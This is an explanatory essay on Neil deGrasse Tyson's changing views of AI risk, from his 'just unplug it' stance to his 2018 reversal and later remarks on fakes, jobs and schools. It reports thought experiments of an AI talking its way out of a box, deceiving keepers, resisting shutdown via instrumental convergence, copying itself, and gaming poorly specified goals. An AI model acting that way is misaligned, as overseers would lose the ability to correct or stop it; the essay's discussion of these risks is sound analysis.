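# Neil deGrasse Tyson's dismissal of AI doom scenarios and his later change of view

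## Who Tyson is and how he first answered warnings about AI

Neil deGrasse Tyson is an American astrophysicist who directs the Hayden Planetarium at the American Museum of Natural History in New York. Most people know him from broadcasting. His guest biography on podcaster Sam Harris's website lists two seasons of the television series *Cosmos*, the podcast *StarTalk*, fifteen books and twenty-one honorary doctorates. For some years Tyson told audiences not to worry about artificial intelligence, because people could always switch off or shoot a machine that got out of hand. He dropped that argument during the museum's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), but sounded reassuring again after ChatGPT appeared. In 2026 he called for a treaty against the most advanced kind of AI. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* takes its headline from that call.

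Tyson has no research record in AI, and his remarks on the subject sometimes reflect that. Quartz's *What we miss about AI when we’re worried about killer robots* described him retelling the plot of the film *I, Robot* and then asking whether Boston Dynamics' robots would one day get mad at people for beating them up. According to the article, the question reflected a misunderstanding of how engineers build and train such systems. But Tyson has a very large audience, and he may be the only scientist many of them have heard discuss AI.

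Tyson does have two direct connections with AI policy and law, which he described while hosting the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), an annual public panel. The first is his service on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. He joined under President Obama, when the board was new and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The board drafted principles for the use of AI in decisions to kill, and Tyson said he was "quite proud" of them. As Schmidt summarised them on stage, the military had to test any such system beforehand and limit its use in time and area. A human who knew in advance what the system would do had to oversee it, and it then had to behave as it had in the tests. Schmidt said that the Pentagon adopted the principles and that he would not change the part on killing today, although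 he thought AI had become far better than people at recognising things and planning. Tyson recalled that the board knew AI would make mistakes and did not want anyone to die of one. This is nearly the opposite of the fear Elon Musk had raised with him in 2015, of a machine that is much too good at what it does.

Tyson's other connection is a class action against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for pirating books to train its models. He told the audience that he belonged to the class and that about nine of his books were among those pirated. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

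Tyson and his critics repeatedly use four terms. *Superintelligence*, which does not exist yet, means AI that outperforms the best humans at every mental task. (At the 2026 debate, Schmidt defined it more strictly, as AI that can do more than all humans combined.) *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of mental work that people do, though Tyson sometimes uses the term for superintelligence as well. An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. This is hard because a system acts on the goal it actually has, which may not be the one its makers meant to give it.

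### Elon Musk on StarTalk, March 2015

By early 2015, several prominent people had warned about AI. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* (2015) suggested that fear of robots and computers might be at its highest since the B movies of the 1950s. Bill Gates had said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned about superintelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking thought that full AI could end the human race, because machines could redesign themselves much faster than humans could evolve. Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had compared AI research to "summoning the demon".

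Tyson interviewed Musk at SpaceX and broadcast the conversation on *StarTalk* on Sunday 22 March. He played it in pieces in the studio and commented on it with Bill Nye, an engineer and television presenter, and the comedian Chuck Nice, so Musk was not there to answer them. Simons (2015), announcing the episode for the show in *Sunday*, told listeners that Musk's fears "aren't shared back in the studio". The transcript of StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk* does not label its speakers, so several of the remarks about AI can be attributed only from press reports or from who is being addressed.

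Musk argued that a digital superintelligence able to rewrite its own program would make itself smarter, and so better at rewriting. This cycle would repeat around the clock on millions of computers. He called it "rapid recursive self improvement" and said it would be "non-logarithmic", presumably meaning that the gains would not tail off. After that, he said, "that's all she wrote". He thought such a machine was maybe more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that people would be like a pet Labrador if they were lucky.

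Tyson extended Musk's comparison of humans to pet labradors. In the transcript, the machines would domesticate us, keeping the docile humans, getting rid of the violent ones and breeding from those who were left. *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'* (Siegel, 2015) attributes this idea to Tyson. Musk then made the more serious part of his argument, which was that everything would depend on the machine's "utility function", meaning the thing it tries to maximise. A machine told to maximise human happiness might conclude that it should kill the unhappy humans, capture the others and inject them with dopamine and serotonin, since those are the chemicals that cause happiness. The machine in this example does not need to be hostile to do this, because the harm comes from a goal that sounded fine when someone typed it in. Musk gave no date or odds, and asked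 only for caution.

Nye answered first. He said a fifth of the world's people had no electricity, and asked why anyone in East Africa would care if a superintelligence took over Chicago. He added that computers depend on somebody "shoveling the coal", and asked what would happen if you unplugged the machine. According to Motherboard, Tyson replied that people like Musk expect the machine to stop you from unplugging it. In the transcript, the objection is that the logic fails because it assumes "that it would let you unplug it". Nye asked how a computer would create the means to prevent that, and said the problem looked solvable.

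There the matter might have become interesting. Instead someone read out a list of three levels of intelligence, narrow, general and super, filed the pocket calculator under the first and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson under the second, and said to Nye: "I kinda agree with you, Bill. At some point, you just unplug the dude." The speaker can only have been Tyson or Nice, and since he sounds like a host working from his notes it was probably Tyson. If so, Tyson put the best objection to unplugging and then sided with unplugging a minute later. (Watson was no general intelligence either. It won at *Jeopardy!*, and counting it as one makes AGI look like a milestone that the world had already passed without any trouble.)

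The conversation then turned to the singularity, an idea popularised by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict the future any more. One speaker, evidently Tyson, wanted Kurzweil on the show but said he was "just not with him on this". Somebody asked what a computer without arms or legs would do, and whether it would chase you down the street. Somebody else suggested that it would use other machines to act for it, and the conversation moved on to thermostats and self-driving cars. A more considered answer from the studio drew on history, saying that machines had taken over physical labour and "it happened slowly and we're fine".

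These replies answer less of Musk's argument than they seem to. Nye's remark about East Africa bears on extinction, because a disaster confined to places with wiring would leave people alive elsewhere, but it assumes that the machine couldn't reach places without wiring. The comparison with industrial machinery assumes a slow change, while Musk's point was that this one would be fast. Nobody in the studio gave a reason to think that self-improvement would be slow, or argued that superintelligence was impossible. Nobody returned to the utility function either, so the happiness example, which doesn't require the machine to be malicious or have legs, went unanswered.

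Motherboard thought the unplugging reply was too simple. It pointed to Stuxnet, a computer virus believed to be the work of the American NSA, which was meant to damage Iranian uranium plants but spread far across the internet. If a superintelligence spread the same way, the only remedy might be to shut down computers that people need. IEET's *Worrying about the Robo-pocalypse Is a First-World Problem* (2016) recorded that Nye was still giving the same answer in August 2016.

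At the end of the episode, the three men said what they feared most. Nice said the dark, and Nye said climate change, then asteroids. The remaining answer, which must be Tyson's, was that "we lack the wisdom to understand our own fate" and so become its victims.

### Machines without emotions

Tyson gave another answer that spring, and it does address what a machine would want. HuffPost had collected views on whether thinking machines might threaten humanity, and Tyson said they were nothing to fear as long as nobody programmed emotions into them. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Should we fear AI?* (2015) called this the only answer in the collection worth listening to and gave an argument for it. The post argues that emotions are programming that evolution gave animals, and that without them an animal would not be motivated to do anything. An AI, it continues, will have only the motives its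 makers give it, so it would have no reason to want to take over the world unless somebody was foolish enough to program in fear, selfishness or the will to survive.

A commenter on the post, DM, replied that the argument addresses the wrong concern. DM said that any task given to a computer is already a goal, and that the danger is a system that pursues its goal very cleverly by means nobody had in mind, which it can do without feelings. DM gave two examples from genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions by trial and selection. In one, experimenters wanted a circuit that would generate a smooth, regular wave. The resulting circuit worked suspiciously well because it was acting as an antenna and picking up such a wave from a nearby source. In the other, the task was to evolve a jointed robot body that could cover as much ground as possible in a short time, and one of the winning designs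 was a tower that fell over.

The blogger's response was sensible but limited. He argued that nobody had put such programs in charge of the power grid, that engineers understand caution, and that people would surely make a powerful AI explain its plan before letting it act. He thought it "profoundly unlikely" that a machine would go from following orders too literally to deceiving the people who gave them. DM didn't see this as much of a jump, because hiding part of the plan would count as following orders if it were the quickest way to complete a clumsily worded task as written.

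DM's objection to Tyson's claim that there is no danger without emotions seems right, since the two programs had no emotions and still defeated the intentions of the people running them. The examples cannot show that anything similar would happen at a scale that matters, and on that question the blogger's point about supervision still had some merit in 2015. The blogger also offered a kinder reading of Tyson and Nye, in which they would deny having said there was nothing to worry about and were only calling the film version of the threat overblown. He admitted that he might be projecting.

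Another *StarTalk* conversation with Nye, which Raw Story's undated article *Bill Nye and Neil deGrasse Tyson laugh off fears of robot uprising* reported, gives that reading some support. Nye brought up the coal again, and this time Tyson argued the robots' side. He said they would control the power grid and would not wait for anyone to plug them in. As for who would shovel the coal, he said, "They will!" He added that needing a source of energy was no special weakness in a robot, since people have to eat three times a day. He still agreed with Nye's conclusion, but for a different reason. Nothing about the threat sounded "impending" to him, and he called a belief that the world was about to end very soon the "perfect setup for a cult". His objection was about timing and the sort of people who make predictions, and it left open what would happen if the machines did eventually arrive.

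### The conversation with Sam Harris, May 2016

In May 2016 Tyson spent nearly two hours on *Waking Up*, the podcast of Sam Harris, a writer who trained in philosophy and neuroscience. Nautilus' article about the conversation, *Why Neil deGrasse Tyson Shuns Sam Harris’ Swamp of Controversy*, reports no remarks about AI from either man. They mainly discussed how scientists with a public following should use it. Tyson saw himself as an educator who would teach people how to think about evidence and leave the politics to them. He did not debate, and he had "no such interest" in getting people to see the world as he did.

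Harris tested the limits of this position. He asked whether, if climate change really is as disastrous as Al Gore thinks and a man who calls it a hoax could become president, a scientist has a duty to say that the man is unfit for office. Tyson did not think so. He argued that voters in a free democracy have the right to choose their politicians, so he saw his job as addressing the public that believed false statements rather than the politician who made them.

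Harris asked about climate, but his question applies to any danger large enough to make neutrality look like a choice. Tyson's answer in 2016 helps to explain why he was so casual about AI. When he joked about robots with Nye, he was expressing an opinion, not campaigning for it, and by his own account he did not much care whether anyone shared it. His call for an international treaty ten years later was a departure from the way he had described his job.

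Harris helped change Tyson's mind, though apparently not through this conversation. On StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries* in early 2019, Tyson said he had been convinced by a programme about AI with Harris, which he had heard as a listener.

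## The argument that a dangerous AI could be unplugged, and why Tyson gave it up

Tyson gave his fullest statement of the unplug argument on the evening he withdrew it. At the end of the American Museum of Natural History's Asimov debate on 13 February 2018, he told the audience he had publicly called himself "fearless" of AI. He had reasoned that if it got unruly he would unplug it or, "since this is America", shoot it, so he saw nothing to fear.

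It is uncertain where Tyson first said this. A week before the debate, Sam Harris told a podcast guest that Tyson had made the remark "on this podcast", which points to Harris's conversation with Tyson in May 2016. But Harris was giving only the gist ("He says things like"), and in his version Tyson fetches a shotgun once the AI has made too many paperclips. The idea of unplugging the AI came up before the gun did, on StarTalk in March 2015, when somebody, probably Tyson, agreed with Bill Nye that you could "just unplug the dude".

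Nye told Big Think that people who can build a computer smart enough to work out that it needs to kill them can also unplug it. But people can start things they are unable to stop, such as brush fires.

### What the plug depends on

Unplugging a dangerous AI works only if someone notices the danger in time and the machine is in one place, where a person can unplug or shoot it. The people in charge must also be willing to stop it, and the machine must be unable to talk them out of it. A robot vacuum cleaner meets all these conditions. Helen Greiner, who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, told the 2018 audience that if one caused trouble, "you just give it a whack".

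Greiner and the other panellists also described, in passing, cases where these conditions fail. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, imagined investigators opening the black box of a self-driving car that had hit a cyclist. They might learn that the car had stayed on course because a sharp turn would have woken the passenger. In his example, nobody had intended that trade-off, and nobody knew about it until after the collision. John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, said that AlphaGo, a program that had beaten world champions at the board game Go, practised against itself on thousands of computers in the cloud, which Tyson described as "up there somewhere". It would be hard for a man with a shotgun to disable a program running on that many machines.

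People may not want to pull the plug, either. Greiner told of a Marine who brought in a military robot called Scooby-Doo that had been blown up. He refused a replacement because this one had gone on more than 18 missions and had saved eleven men on one of them. He had grown attached to it even though it did nothing to win his affection. Tyson said that nobody would now go back to having a driver on the tram between airport terminals, and people who depend on a system that heavily will think hard before they cut its power. An audience member asked whether pulling the plug on a sentient machine would be murder, even if it had tried to kill you. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI and heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that the law already lets the police stop a human who tries to kill someone.

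### AI in a box

The podcast Tyson had heard dealt with the remaining possibility, that the machine might persuade its keeper. The guest, whose name Tyson had forgotten on stage, was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The podcast's page, Making Sense's *AI* (2018), dates the episode to 6 February. In the published transcript, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI"*, Harris puts Tyson's remark to Yudkowsky, just as Tyson described. Tyson told the audience that he had changed his mind two days earlier, so the change came at about the time he flew home from the United Arab Emirates.

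Harris cited Tyson's remark as one of two common reasons for not worrying about AI. The physicist David Deutsch had given the other, that AI would be an extension of us and would inherit our values as children do. Tyson's reason did not depend on the machine's values, because he assumed a person could shoot it if those values turned out to be bad.

Harris answered with a thought experiment called AI in a box. In it, the builders of a very capable AI keep it disconnected from the internet, the financial markets and bank records, but it can still communicate with a human keeper, who can decide to release it. Harris thought that anyone building an AI that might become superintelligent should isolate it this way, though he was not sure they would. Yudkowsky said isolation would not save you from something significantly smarter than you are.

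Yudkowsky thought Tyson's mistake was to give the machine a stupid plan. The machine demands money and an internet connection, and the human laughs and shoots it. Yudkowsky suggested that Tyson ask what he would do if he were in the box and someone who thought more slowly were pointing a gun at him. Presumably Tyson would be pleasant and useful, and would keep quiet about anything likely to get him shot.

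Yudkowsky argued more generally that "humans are not secure software". In tic-tac-toe, you can work through every possible game and say for certain what even the cleverest opponent cannot do, but a brain is too complicated and too poorly understood for that. He compared the keeper to someone in the Middle Ages who could study the whole design of an air conditioner and still not know that it would cool a room, because it relies on laws of nature unknown to him. Yudkowsky called this "cognitive uncontainability".

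Yudkowsky told Harris about two role-playing games in which he played the AI and someone else played its keeper. The keeper let him out both times. He has kept what he said to the keeper secret, because his point was that a keeper cannot know beforehand what the AI will try. Harris guessed at bribes and threats. For instance, an AI might win over a researcher by finding a cure for the researcher's sick child.

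Harris then asked why a machine would want to manipulate anybody. Yudkowsky answered with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips still has a reason to deceive people, because they will give it more resources if they think it is nice. Yudkowsky also cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a sufficiently intelligent machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop you switching it off.

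Tyson had heard a weaker form of this objection on StarTalk in 2015, but people there suggested physical obstacles to unplugging the machine, such as a private nuclear reactor, so the conversation turned to who would run the reactor. Yudkowsky's machine needs no physical obstacle because it influences the person who might unplug it.

### The panel and the epiphany

The panel hardly discussed confining or unplugging an AI during the main part of the debate. Tyson had seated the two academics, Tegmark and Wellman, on either side of the three panelists from industry, which he said was deliberate. The third industry panelist was Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson.

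Tyson asked each of the industry panellists whether people should fear AI, and they said general AI was too remote to worry about. Giannandrea said small children learn from a few examples, while computers need hundreds of thousands or millions. He added that a child who learns chess can also play tic-tac-toe, but Google's Go program could not unless somebody programmed it to. Puri said a computer needed about 750 pictures to recognise a cat, and that if he had shown his baby daughter that many, she would still be confused at sixteen. Greiner had said earlier that general AI would require inventions that nobody can schedule. Giannandrea's main complaint was that frightening talk about AGI puts people off medical and driving systems that could save lives. Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots* had reported a similar complaint in 2015 from researchers who thought Musk's warnings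 had a chilling effect on their work.

The examples about cats and tic-tac-toe are now out of date, since a single model can handle both and also write software. Even in 2018 they did not fully answer Tegmark and Wellman, because neither had said that general AI was close. Tegmark said that most AI researchers in recent surveys expected it in perhaps 30 or 40 years, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks had told him it would take at least 300. Tegmark asked whether Giannandrea would ignore climate change because it was a few decades away. Giannandrea answered that we know the timeline for global warming but have no idea of the timeline for AGI.

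Wellman took the same uncertainty about when superintelligence would arrive as a reason to prepare, because it might come sooner than people think. He seems to have had the better argument, since not knowing the date is a poor reason to wait if preparation takes a long time. Tegmark thought it would, and he did not want anyone to be working out how to teach a superintelligence right from wrong the night before it was switched on.

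Tegmark also remarked that in every such debate the academics say this might happen and the people from companies say everything will be fine. He wanted to ask the companies' panellists again over a beer, off camera. The audience enjoyed this, but his point was about motives and did not address Giannandrea's technical barriers.

Tyson's own doubt that evening was about consciousness. He said the many books about it show that nobody understands it, so nobody can simply declare that a smart enough computer will have it. Wellman and Tegmark thought this didn't matter, because a machine that can do any job as well as a person raises the same problems whether or not it is conscious. When somebody in the audience asked about machines that learn emotions, Tegmark said that a heat-seeking missile has no emotions, but you still wouldn't want one chasing you. His example counters Tyson's 2015 view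 that machines without emotions were nothing to fear.

After the last question of the night, Tyson asked to share "an A.I. epiphany", described his old plan to unplug or shoot the machine, and recounted the podcast. He explained that a powerful AI that could take over the world through the internet and the economy seems safe if you just leave it in a box. Tyson remembered the guest replying, "It gets out of the box every time."

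Tyson concluded that the machine would be smarter than he was and would understand human emotions, including what he felt, wanted and needed, so it could convince him to let it out. "Then it controls the world," he said. He added that nobody had to work out what the machine's argument would be. He gave the example of chimpanzees who have agreed not to enter a room because something bad will happen there. People, being much smarter, toss in a banana and catch the chimp that goes in after it. The chimp had never imagined that anyone would show up with a banana. Likewise, he argued, a machine that much smarter than us would see solutions we cannot imagine.

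Tyson repeated that the AI gets out every time, then said, "Yes, we're all going to die. No." The audience laughed, and he thanked the panel. He had taken back only the prediction that everyone would die, and a year later he was still convinced that the AI would get out. Quartz reported that he had opened the evening with a video of two robots getting through a door and a viewer's comment that we were all going to die. In the same article, published the next day, Quartz complained that science fiction had crowded out discussion of the algorithms that judges and police already use. The article did not mention Tyson's change of mind.

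### How much the box proves

Tyson's claim that the keeper gives in "every time" is stronger than what Yudkowsky said in their exchange about the box. Yudkowsky said that a keeper cannot foresee everything a smarter mind might try, and so cannot promise to hold out. That does not mean the keeper always gives in, and two games that the winner chose to talk about do not show it either. The keeper in a game also has much less at stake than a real one would.

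The case for "every time" is stronger if the keeper has to keep refusing for years, because the machine only has to succeed once. If each conversation gives it just a 1% chance of getting out, and the chances are independent, the probability that the keeper lasts through *n* conversations is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37% after a hundred conversations and under 1% after five hundred.

People could be better placed than the chimps, which had not built their captors and could not decide as a group whether to take the banana. Human keepers could limit the machine to yes-or-no answers or require several people to agree to a release. Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe example gives this some support, because a narrow enough channel might leave so few moves that people could check them all. But a machine confined so tightly is not much use, and its owners presumably built it to be useful. Giannandrea had argued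 on stage that seven or eight billion people who talk and cooperate are far more powerful than a single AGI. Wellman replied that people exchange far less through speech than linked computers can. And in the thought experiment, the machine deals only with whoever is on duty.

Tyson was right to drop the argument, because a guard who is less intelligent than the prisoner is unreliable. But his reason for dropping it is irrelevant to whether anybody will build a superintelligence, the question the panel had disagreed about. Tyson also didn't explain why the machine would do harm once it was out. He went straight from its release to its control of the world and left out instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky uses to explain why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would try to acquire resources. Yudkowsky told Harris that people could build a mind that would not deceive them, if they knew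 how. He was afraid that somebody would finish a careless version two years before the safe one.

### Switching off the systems that exist

The argument that a dangerous AI could be unplugged is easier to defend for present systems. Greiner said robots would be safe for business reasons, because owners would scrap or return a dangerous one and somebody would sue. Puri, arguing that AGI was far off, pointed out that a single graphics processor drew around 250 watts and that a very narrow task took thousands of them, while a brain uses 20 watts. His figures also support the unplugging argument, because a system that needs a building full of processors cannot easily escape, and its operator can cut the power or withdraw the service.

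In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky also tells Harris that deception becomes a problem once a machine can look at people and figure out how they work. It isn't a problem with a program that plays Go, or even with one that combines twenty separate skills. So unplugging is a reliable way to stop a Roomba, but it becomes less reliable as systems get better at understanding whoever controls the plug.

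## What Tyson said after ChatGPT about fakes, jobs, schools and the singularity

In 2018 Tyson had accepted that a superintelligent machine could talk its way out of any box. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, he was again telling people to calm down. In early May, as executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI visited the White House to discuss AI's risks, he gave an interview to the podcast *Fox News Rundown*. According to Fox News Radio's *The Rise of A.I*, he thought that some of the concerns were real but many were overblown, and that our culture would adjust to AI as it had to other technologies. He also wanted some rules for AI.

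Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had published a letter that March asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. According to Fox News' *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'*, Tyson called a pause "completely unrealistic", because countries all over the world cared about AI and a letter would not stop them. He thought the signatories should have asked everyone to redouble their efforts to foresee and prevent the bad things AI could do. He was right that no pause would follow, but he did not address whether one was needed.

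At the Rev 4 technology conference, somebody asked Tyson whether he was optimistic or pessimistic about AI. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reported that he pointed to navigation apps and the time that computers save people. He agreed that AI needed some checks and balances but dismissed the idea of AI overlords. When heads of AI companies say that we should fear it, he said, "we presume they understand what they're talking about". This is a fair warning against deferring to authority, though it applies equally to Tyson, an astrophysicist, when he says there is little to fear.

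### New technology becomes ordinary

Tyson explained his calm most fully to the theologian Ilia Delio in *Star-struck and AI Futures with Neil deGrasse Tyson (Part 1)*, from Hunger for Wholeness. He saw "no extra reason to freak out now than you ever had". Neural networks, he said, had been making discoveries in astrophysics for decades. A phone could find the nearest Starbucks and get you there before it closed, with no human involved in the decision, and nobody called that AI. Computers had beaten people at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!*, but he said the "liberal arts world" panicked only when computers began writing term papers.

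He made the same argument before and after 2023. At the American Museum of Natural History's 2018 debate, his examples were the driverless airport tram and the 1970s film *Airport*, in which he had been surprised to see four people in the cockpit of a fairly small plane. In 2026 he recalled the advertisements in which the director Martin Scorsese chatted with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. They had amazed him at the time, but he said nobody now thinks of Siri as AI.

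Much of this is right as history, but as a forecast it depends on the next machine resembling the earlier ones. Each of Tyson's examples does a limited job towards a goal that a person chose. If a navigation app makes a mistake, a driver arrives late and the company corrects the map. People could get used to such tools because they survived the errors and had time to fix them. We can learn little from that experience about a system that outperforms people at everything, including at spotting and resisting their corrections. Tyson also remarked that the airport tram's doors don't decapitate anyone, but presumably that is because an engineer worried that they could hurt someone.

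Tyson told Delio that the people developing a technology were never the ones who panicked, only those who suddenly encountered it. This was untrue of AI in 2023, when many researchers were giving dire warnings, and Tyson himself complained at Rev 4 about AI leaders who were afraid. By 2026 he had narrowed the argument, telling the American Museum of Natural History's audience that people absorb each "incremental" advance but making an exception for AGI, which "may be dangerous". The exception makes the argument much better, but it no longer reassures people who were already worried about superintelligence.

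### Fakes

Tyson told Fox that the immediate threat was AI's ability to fake things, including people's voices. He then wondered whether the fakes might become so good that nobody would trust the internet for anything and "we just have to simply shut it down". He said the internet had had a good run of thirty years and that this could be AI's greatest gift to it. It is hard to tell how serious he was, but his reasoning seems to be that people who distrust everything online can't be fooled by it.

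InformationWeek objected that Tyson was presuming too much about what the public would embrace or reject. A member of the 2018 audience had already said that people on Twitter would call a post's author a bot if they disagreed with the post. These people disbelieved only what they disliked, so they were not becoming harder to fool. General distrust also does damage. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at Berkeley, told Fox News that he now felt a "lingering doubt" whenever he saw a president or a reporter speak. Someone caught on a genuine recording can exploit that doubt.

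In 2018, Tyson had said the answer to fakes was education. He said schools have children for many years and could teach them how the internet might dupe them, just as they learn to beware of con artists. He thought it unrealistic to expect a whole industry to change "so that they don't hurt us". Google's Giannandrea accepted more responsibility for the industry than Tyson asked of it. He said humans still wrote most fake news, but he feared systems that could generate text and video no technology could tell from the real thing, and he expected an arms race between forgers and detectors. In such a race, what children learn about spotting fakes may be out of date by the time they leave school.

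By 2026, people had deepfaked Tyson many times. He didn't like it, but he pointed out that he was not a politician and could not declare war on anyone.

### Jobs

Tyson has worried about jobs for longer than he has worried about fakes, though not consistently. In 2018 he told the panel he had seen a statistic that 70% of men drive some kind of vehicle for a living. He said it might be exaggerated but "the sense of it is surely accurate". It can't be, because that would leave only 30% of men to do every other job. His concern, which did not depend on the figure, was that driverless vehicles would put drivers out of work, and he wasn't sure that anyone was taking this into account. Giannandrea replied that people had always found other jobs and that automating all transport would take many decades. Tyson asked whether the worry was a little Luddite, and Giannandrea said it was not.

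Tyson was untroubled when he spoke with Delio in 2023. He said that machines had replaced human muscle, that robots now built cars better than people had, and that computers were replacing brain power in the same way. "I'll use my brain for other things," he said. That is easier for a famous astrophysicist to say than for someone whose employer was paying for the brainwork that a computer now does.

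In 2026 Tyson worried about jobs again, and this time he gave a reason. He said that car repair shops had opened when buggy-whip makers went out of business, but that AI's pace "seems faster than what society's capacity to respond might be". He asked whether there would be a whole class of unemployed people who could not afford what the AI that replaced them was selling. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, noted that farming had once employed something like 95% of people and now employed 2%, yet the rest were not out of work. Tyson pointed out that this change had taken a century. Schmidt had just told them that AI companies were replacing their models every three or four months. Tyson's point that people adapt when they have time is the best objection to his own argument from GPS and Siri.

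Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental costs at the University of Southern California, said another difference was that earlier machines took over menial work and were supposed to leave people the creative and intellectual work, but AI threatens that work too. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, urged employers in the audience to keep their staff and do more if AI made everyone twice as productive, instead of doing the same amount with half the people. Tyson suggested that AI would make half as many people twice as productive. His view seems more realistic, since a firm whose rivals cut their wage bills may be under pressure to do the same.

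### Creativity

Tyson was calmer about artists. He compared the teams who develop a lead designer's idea to the assistants in a Renaissance workshop, who copied their master's style. AI is good at this sort of copying, and can reproduce Van Gogh's colours and swirls if you ask for a scene as he would have painted it. But Tyson doubted that a system trained on other people's work could produce the scene "in the style of no artist who has ever lived". He thought AI would push people to expect more originality of themselves.

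One of the panellists answered with the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. (The speaker labels in the museum's transcript are muddled here, so it is unclear which one.) Brahe looked at the sky each night and wrote down where Mars was. A program trained to predict the next entry in his journal can't look at the sky, so to predict really well it would have to work out how planets move. Brahe never worked that out, but Johannes Kepler did, using Brahe's records. Predicting what a person wrote can therefore require knowing more than the writer knew, and training on human text does not limit a system to what humans can do.

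The panellist left open whether current systems were doing this. A program might also predict the position of Mars fairly well without Kepler's laws, as astronomers had for centuries by adding circles to circles. But the main point is still right, and AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

It less clearly answers Tyson's question about art, because he had himself distinguished art from science. In Club Random's *Neil deGrasse Tyson* (2026), a rerun of a conversation recorded with the comedian Bill Maher in 2023, Tyson said that nobody else would ever have painted *The Starry Night* if Van Gogh had not, but that somebody would eventually have found relativity without Einstein. In Tyson's own field, creative ideas can be tested against nature. Kepler's laws, like relativity, were there to be found. There is no right answer for a picture in no one's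 style, and Tyson did not say who would decide whether a machine had succeeded in making one.

In 2018 he had been more willing to credit machines with originality. He suggested that one might invent a higher aesthetic than any we have imagined, and when the panel seemed doubtful, he cited a move by Google's Go program that no human had thought of. Experts watching the match had taken it for a mistake. Giannandrea also described a later version that learned without seeing any human games and beat the version that had studied them. So a machine doesn't have to learn from what people have already done. But winning or losing shows whether a Go program's strange move was good, and painting has no comparable test.

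### Schoolwork

Tyson discussed ChatGPT and education in most detail in the 2025 StarTalk episode *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna*. Kosmyna, a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab, had invited 54 students from the Boston area to write short essays on questions such as what happiness is, with twenty minutes for each. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google's search engine and the third used no tools. All wore headsets that recorded their brains' electrical activity, which Kosmyna used to estimate how much different parts of the brain were communicating.

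Communication between brain areas was greatest in the students who worked unaided and least in those who used ChatGPT. The search group had a lot of activity in the visual areas. A minute after finishing their first essay, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote anything from it, and 15% felt that it was not theirs at all. They got better at quoting in later sessions, when they knew the question was coming, but still lagged behind the other groups. Their essays also resembled one another. When the topic was happiness, the ChatGPT users wrote about careers and the search users about giving. Two English teachers, who did not know about the groups, described many of the ChatGPT essays as "soulless" and asked whether two of the students had sat next to each other, although each student had been alone in a room.

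Eighteen students came back for a final session, in which Kosmyna swapped the conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT and now worked without it showed less communication between brain areas than the unaided group had, while those who had started unaided and now got ChatGPT showed more. She took this as a hint that students should learn the basics of a subject first and get the tool later, perhaps in the second semester.

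With 18 people divided between two conditions, the result is at most a hint. Lower brain activity is not a sign of harm, since one would expect the brain to do less when a tool is doing the writing, and Kosmyna said her results did not show people becoming stupid or lazy. The failure to quote is more worrying for a teacher, because the point of setting an essay is usually for the student to remember something about it.

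One of the hosts asked whether handing work to AI might free the mind for other things. Somebody, evidently Tyson, said he hoped so and brought up buggy whips. Kosmyna answered that nobody had yet shown that it frees anything. She also mentioned research finding that the more people use GPS, the worse they become at remembering places and recognising landmarks. GPS was one of Tyson's favourite examples of a technology that people had absorbed without fuss, but they may have lost something without noticing.

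Tyson saw a benefit in students' use of ChatGPT to cheat. He said it exposed the fact that "school systems value grades more than students value learning". If teachers could test students only by questioning them in person, students would have to learn, and some would find that they liked it. The idea is attractive, but questioning students one at a time is hard in large classes. Callison-Burch told the 2026 audience that his last AI class had 650 students. When Tyson asked if AI was grading their papers, Callison-Burch said he wasn't sure he was allowed to say.

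### Two guests who wanted limits

*StarTalk* also invited guests who were more worried about AI than Tyson was. The Future of Life Institute sponsored the episode *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, in which he interviewed two winners of the institute's 2024 award.

Friedman, a professor at the University of Washington, wants engineers to treat human values as a design constraint, like cost or weight, and to consult everyone whom a technology will affect. Tyson objected, asking why an inventor should have to design a thing her way when it could be her job to persuade people to use it ethically. "Is there an ethical knife?" he said. Friedman replied that discovering how nature works is different from building tools and releasing them into society, and that she wanted the constraints only on the tools. Tyson said he agreed with that. She gave the example of Washington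 State's courts, which had asked her laboratory to consult people about the courts' rules on technology. Former prisoners said they would want to hear a denial of parole from a human being, and the courts added a principle about human contact.

Omohundro had worked on AI for forty years, and for the first twenty he thought it was wholly good. Then he worked out that even a chess program, if it could reason about its situation, would show the instrumental convergence Yudkowsky had described to Harris, and would also try to copy itself. He expected AI that could do this within a year or two. He wanted to keep AI as a tool that cannot act on its own, and to build chips whose limits engineers could prove mathematically.

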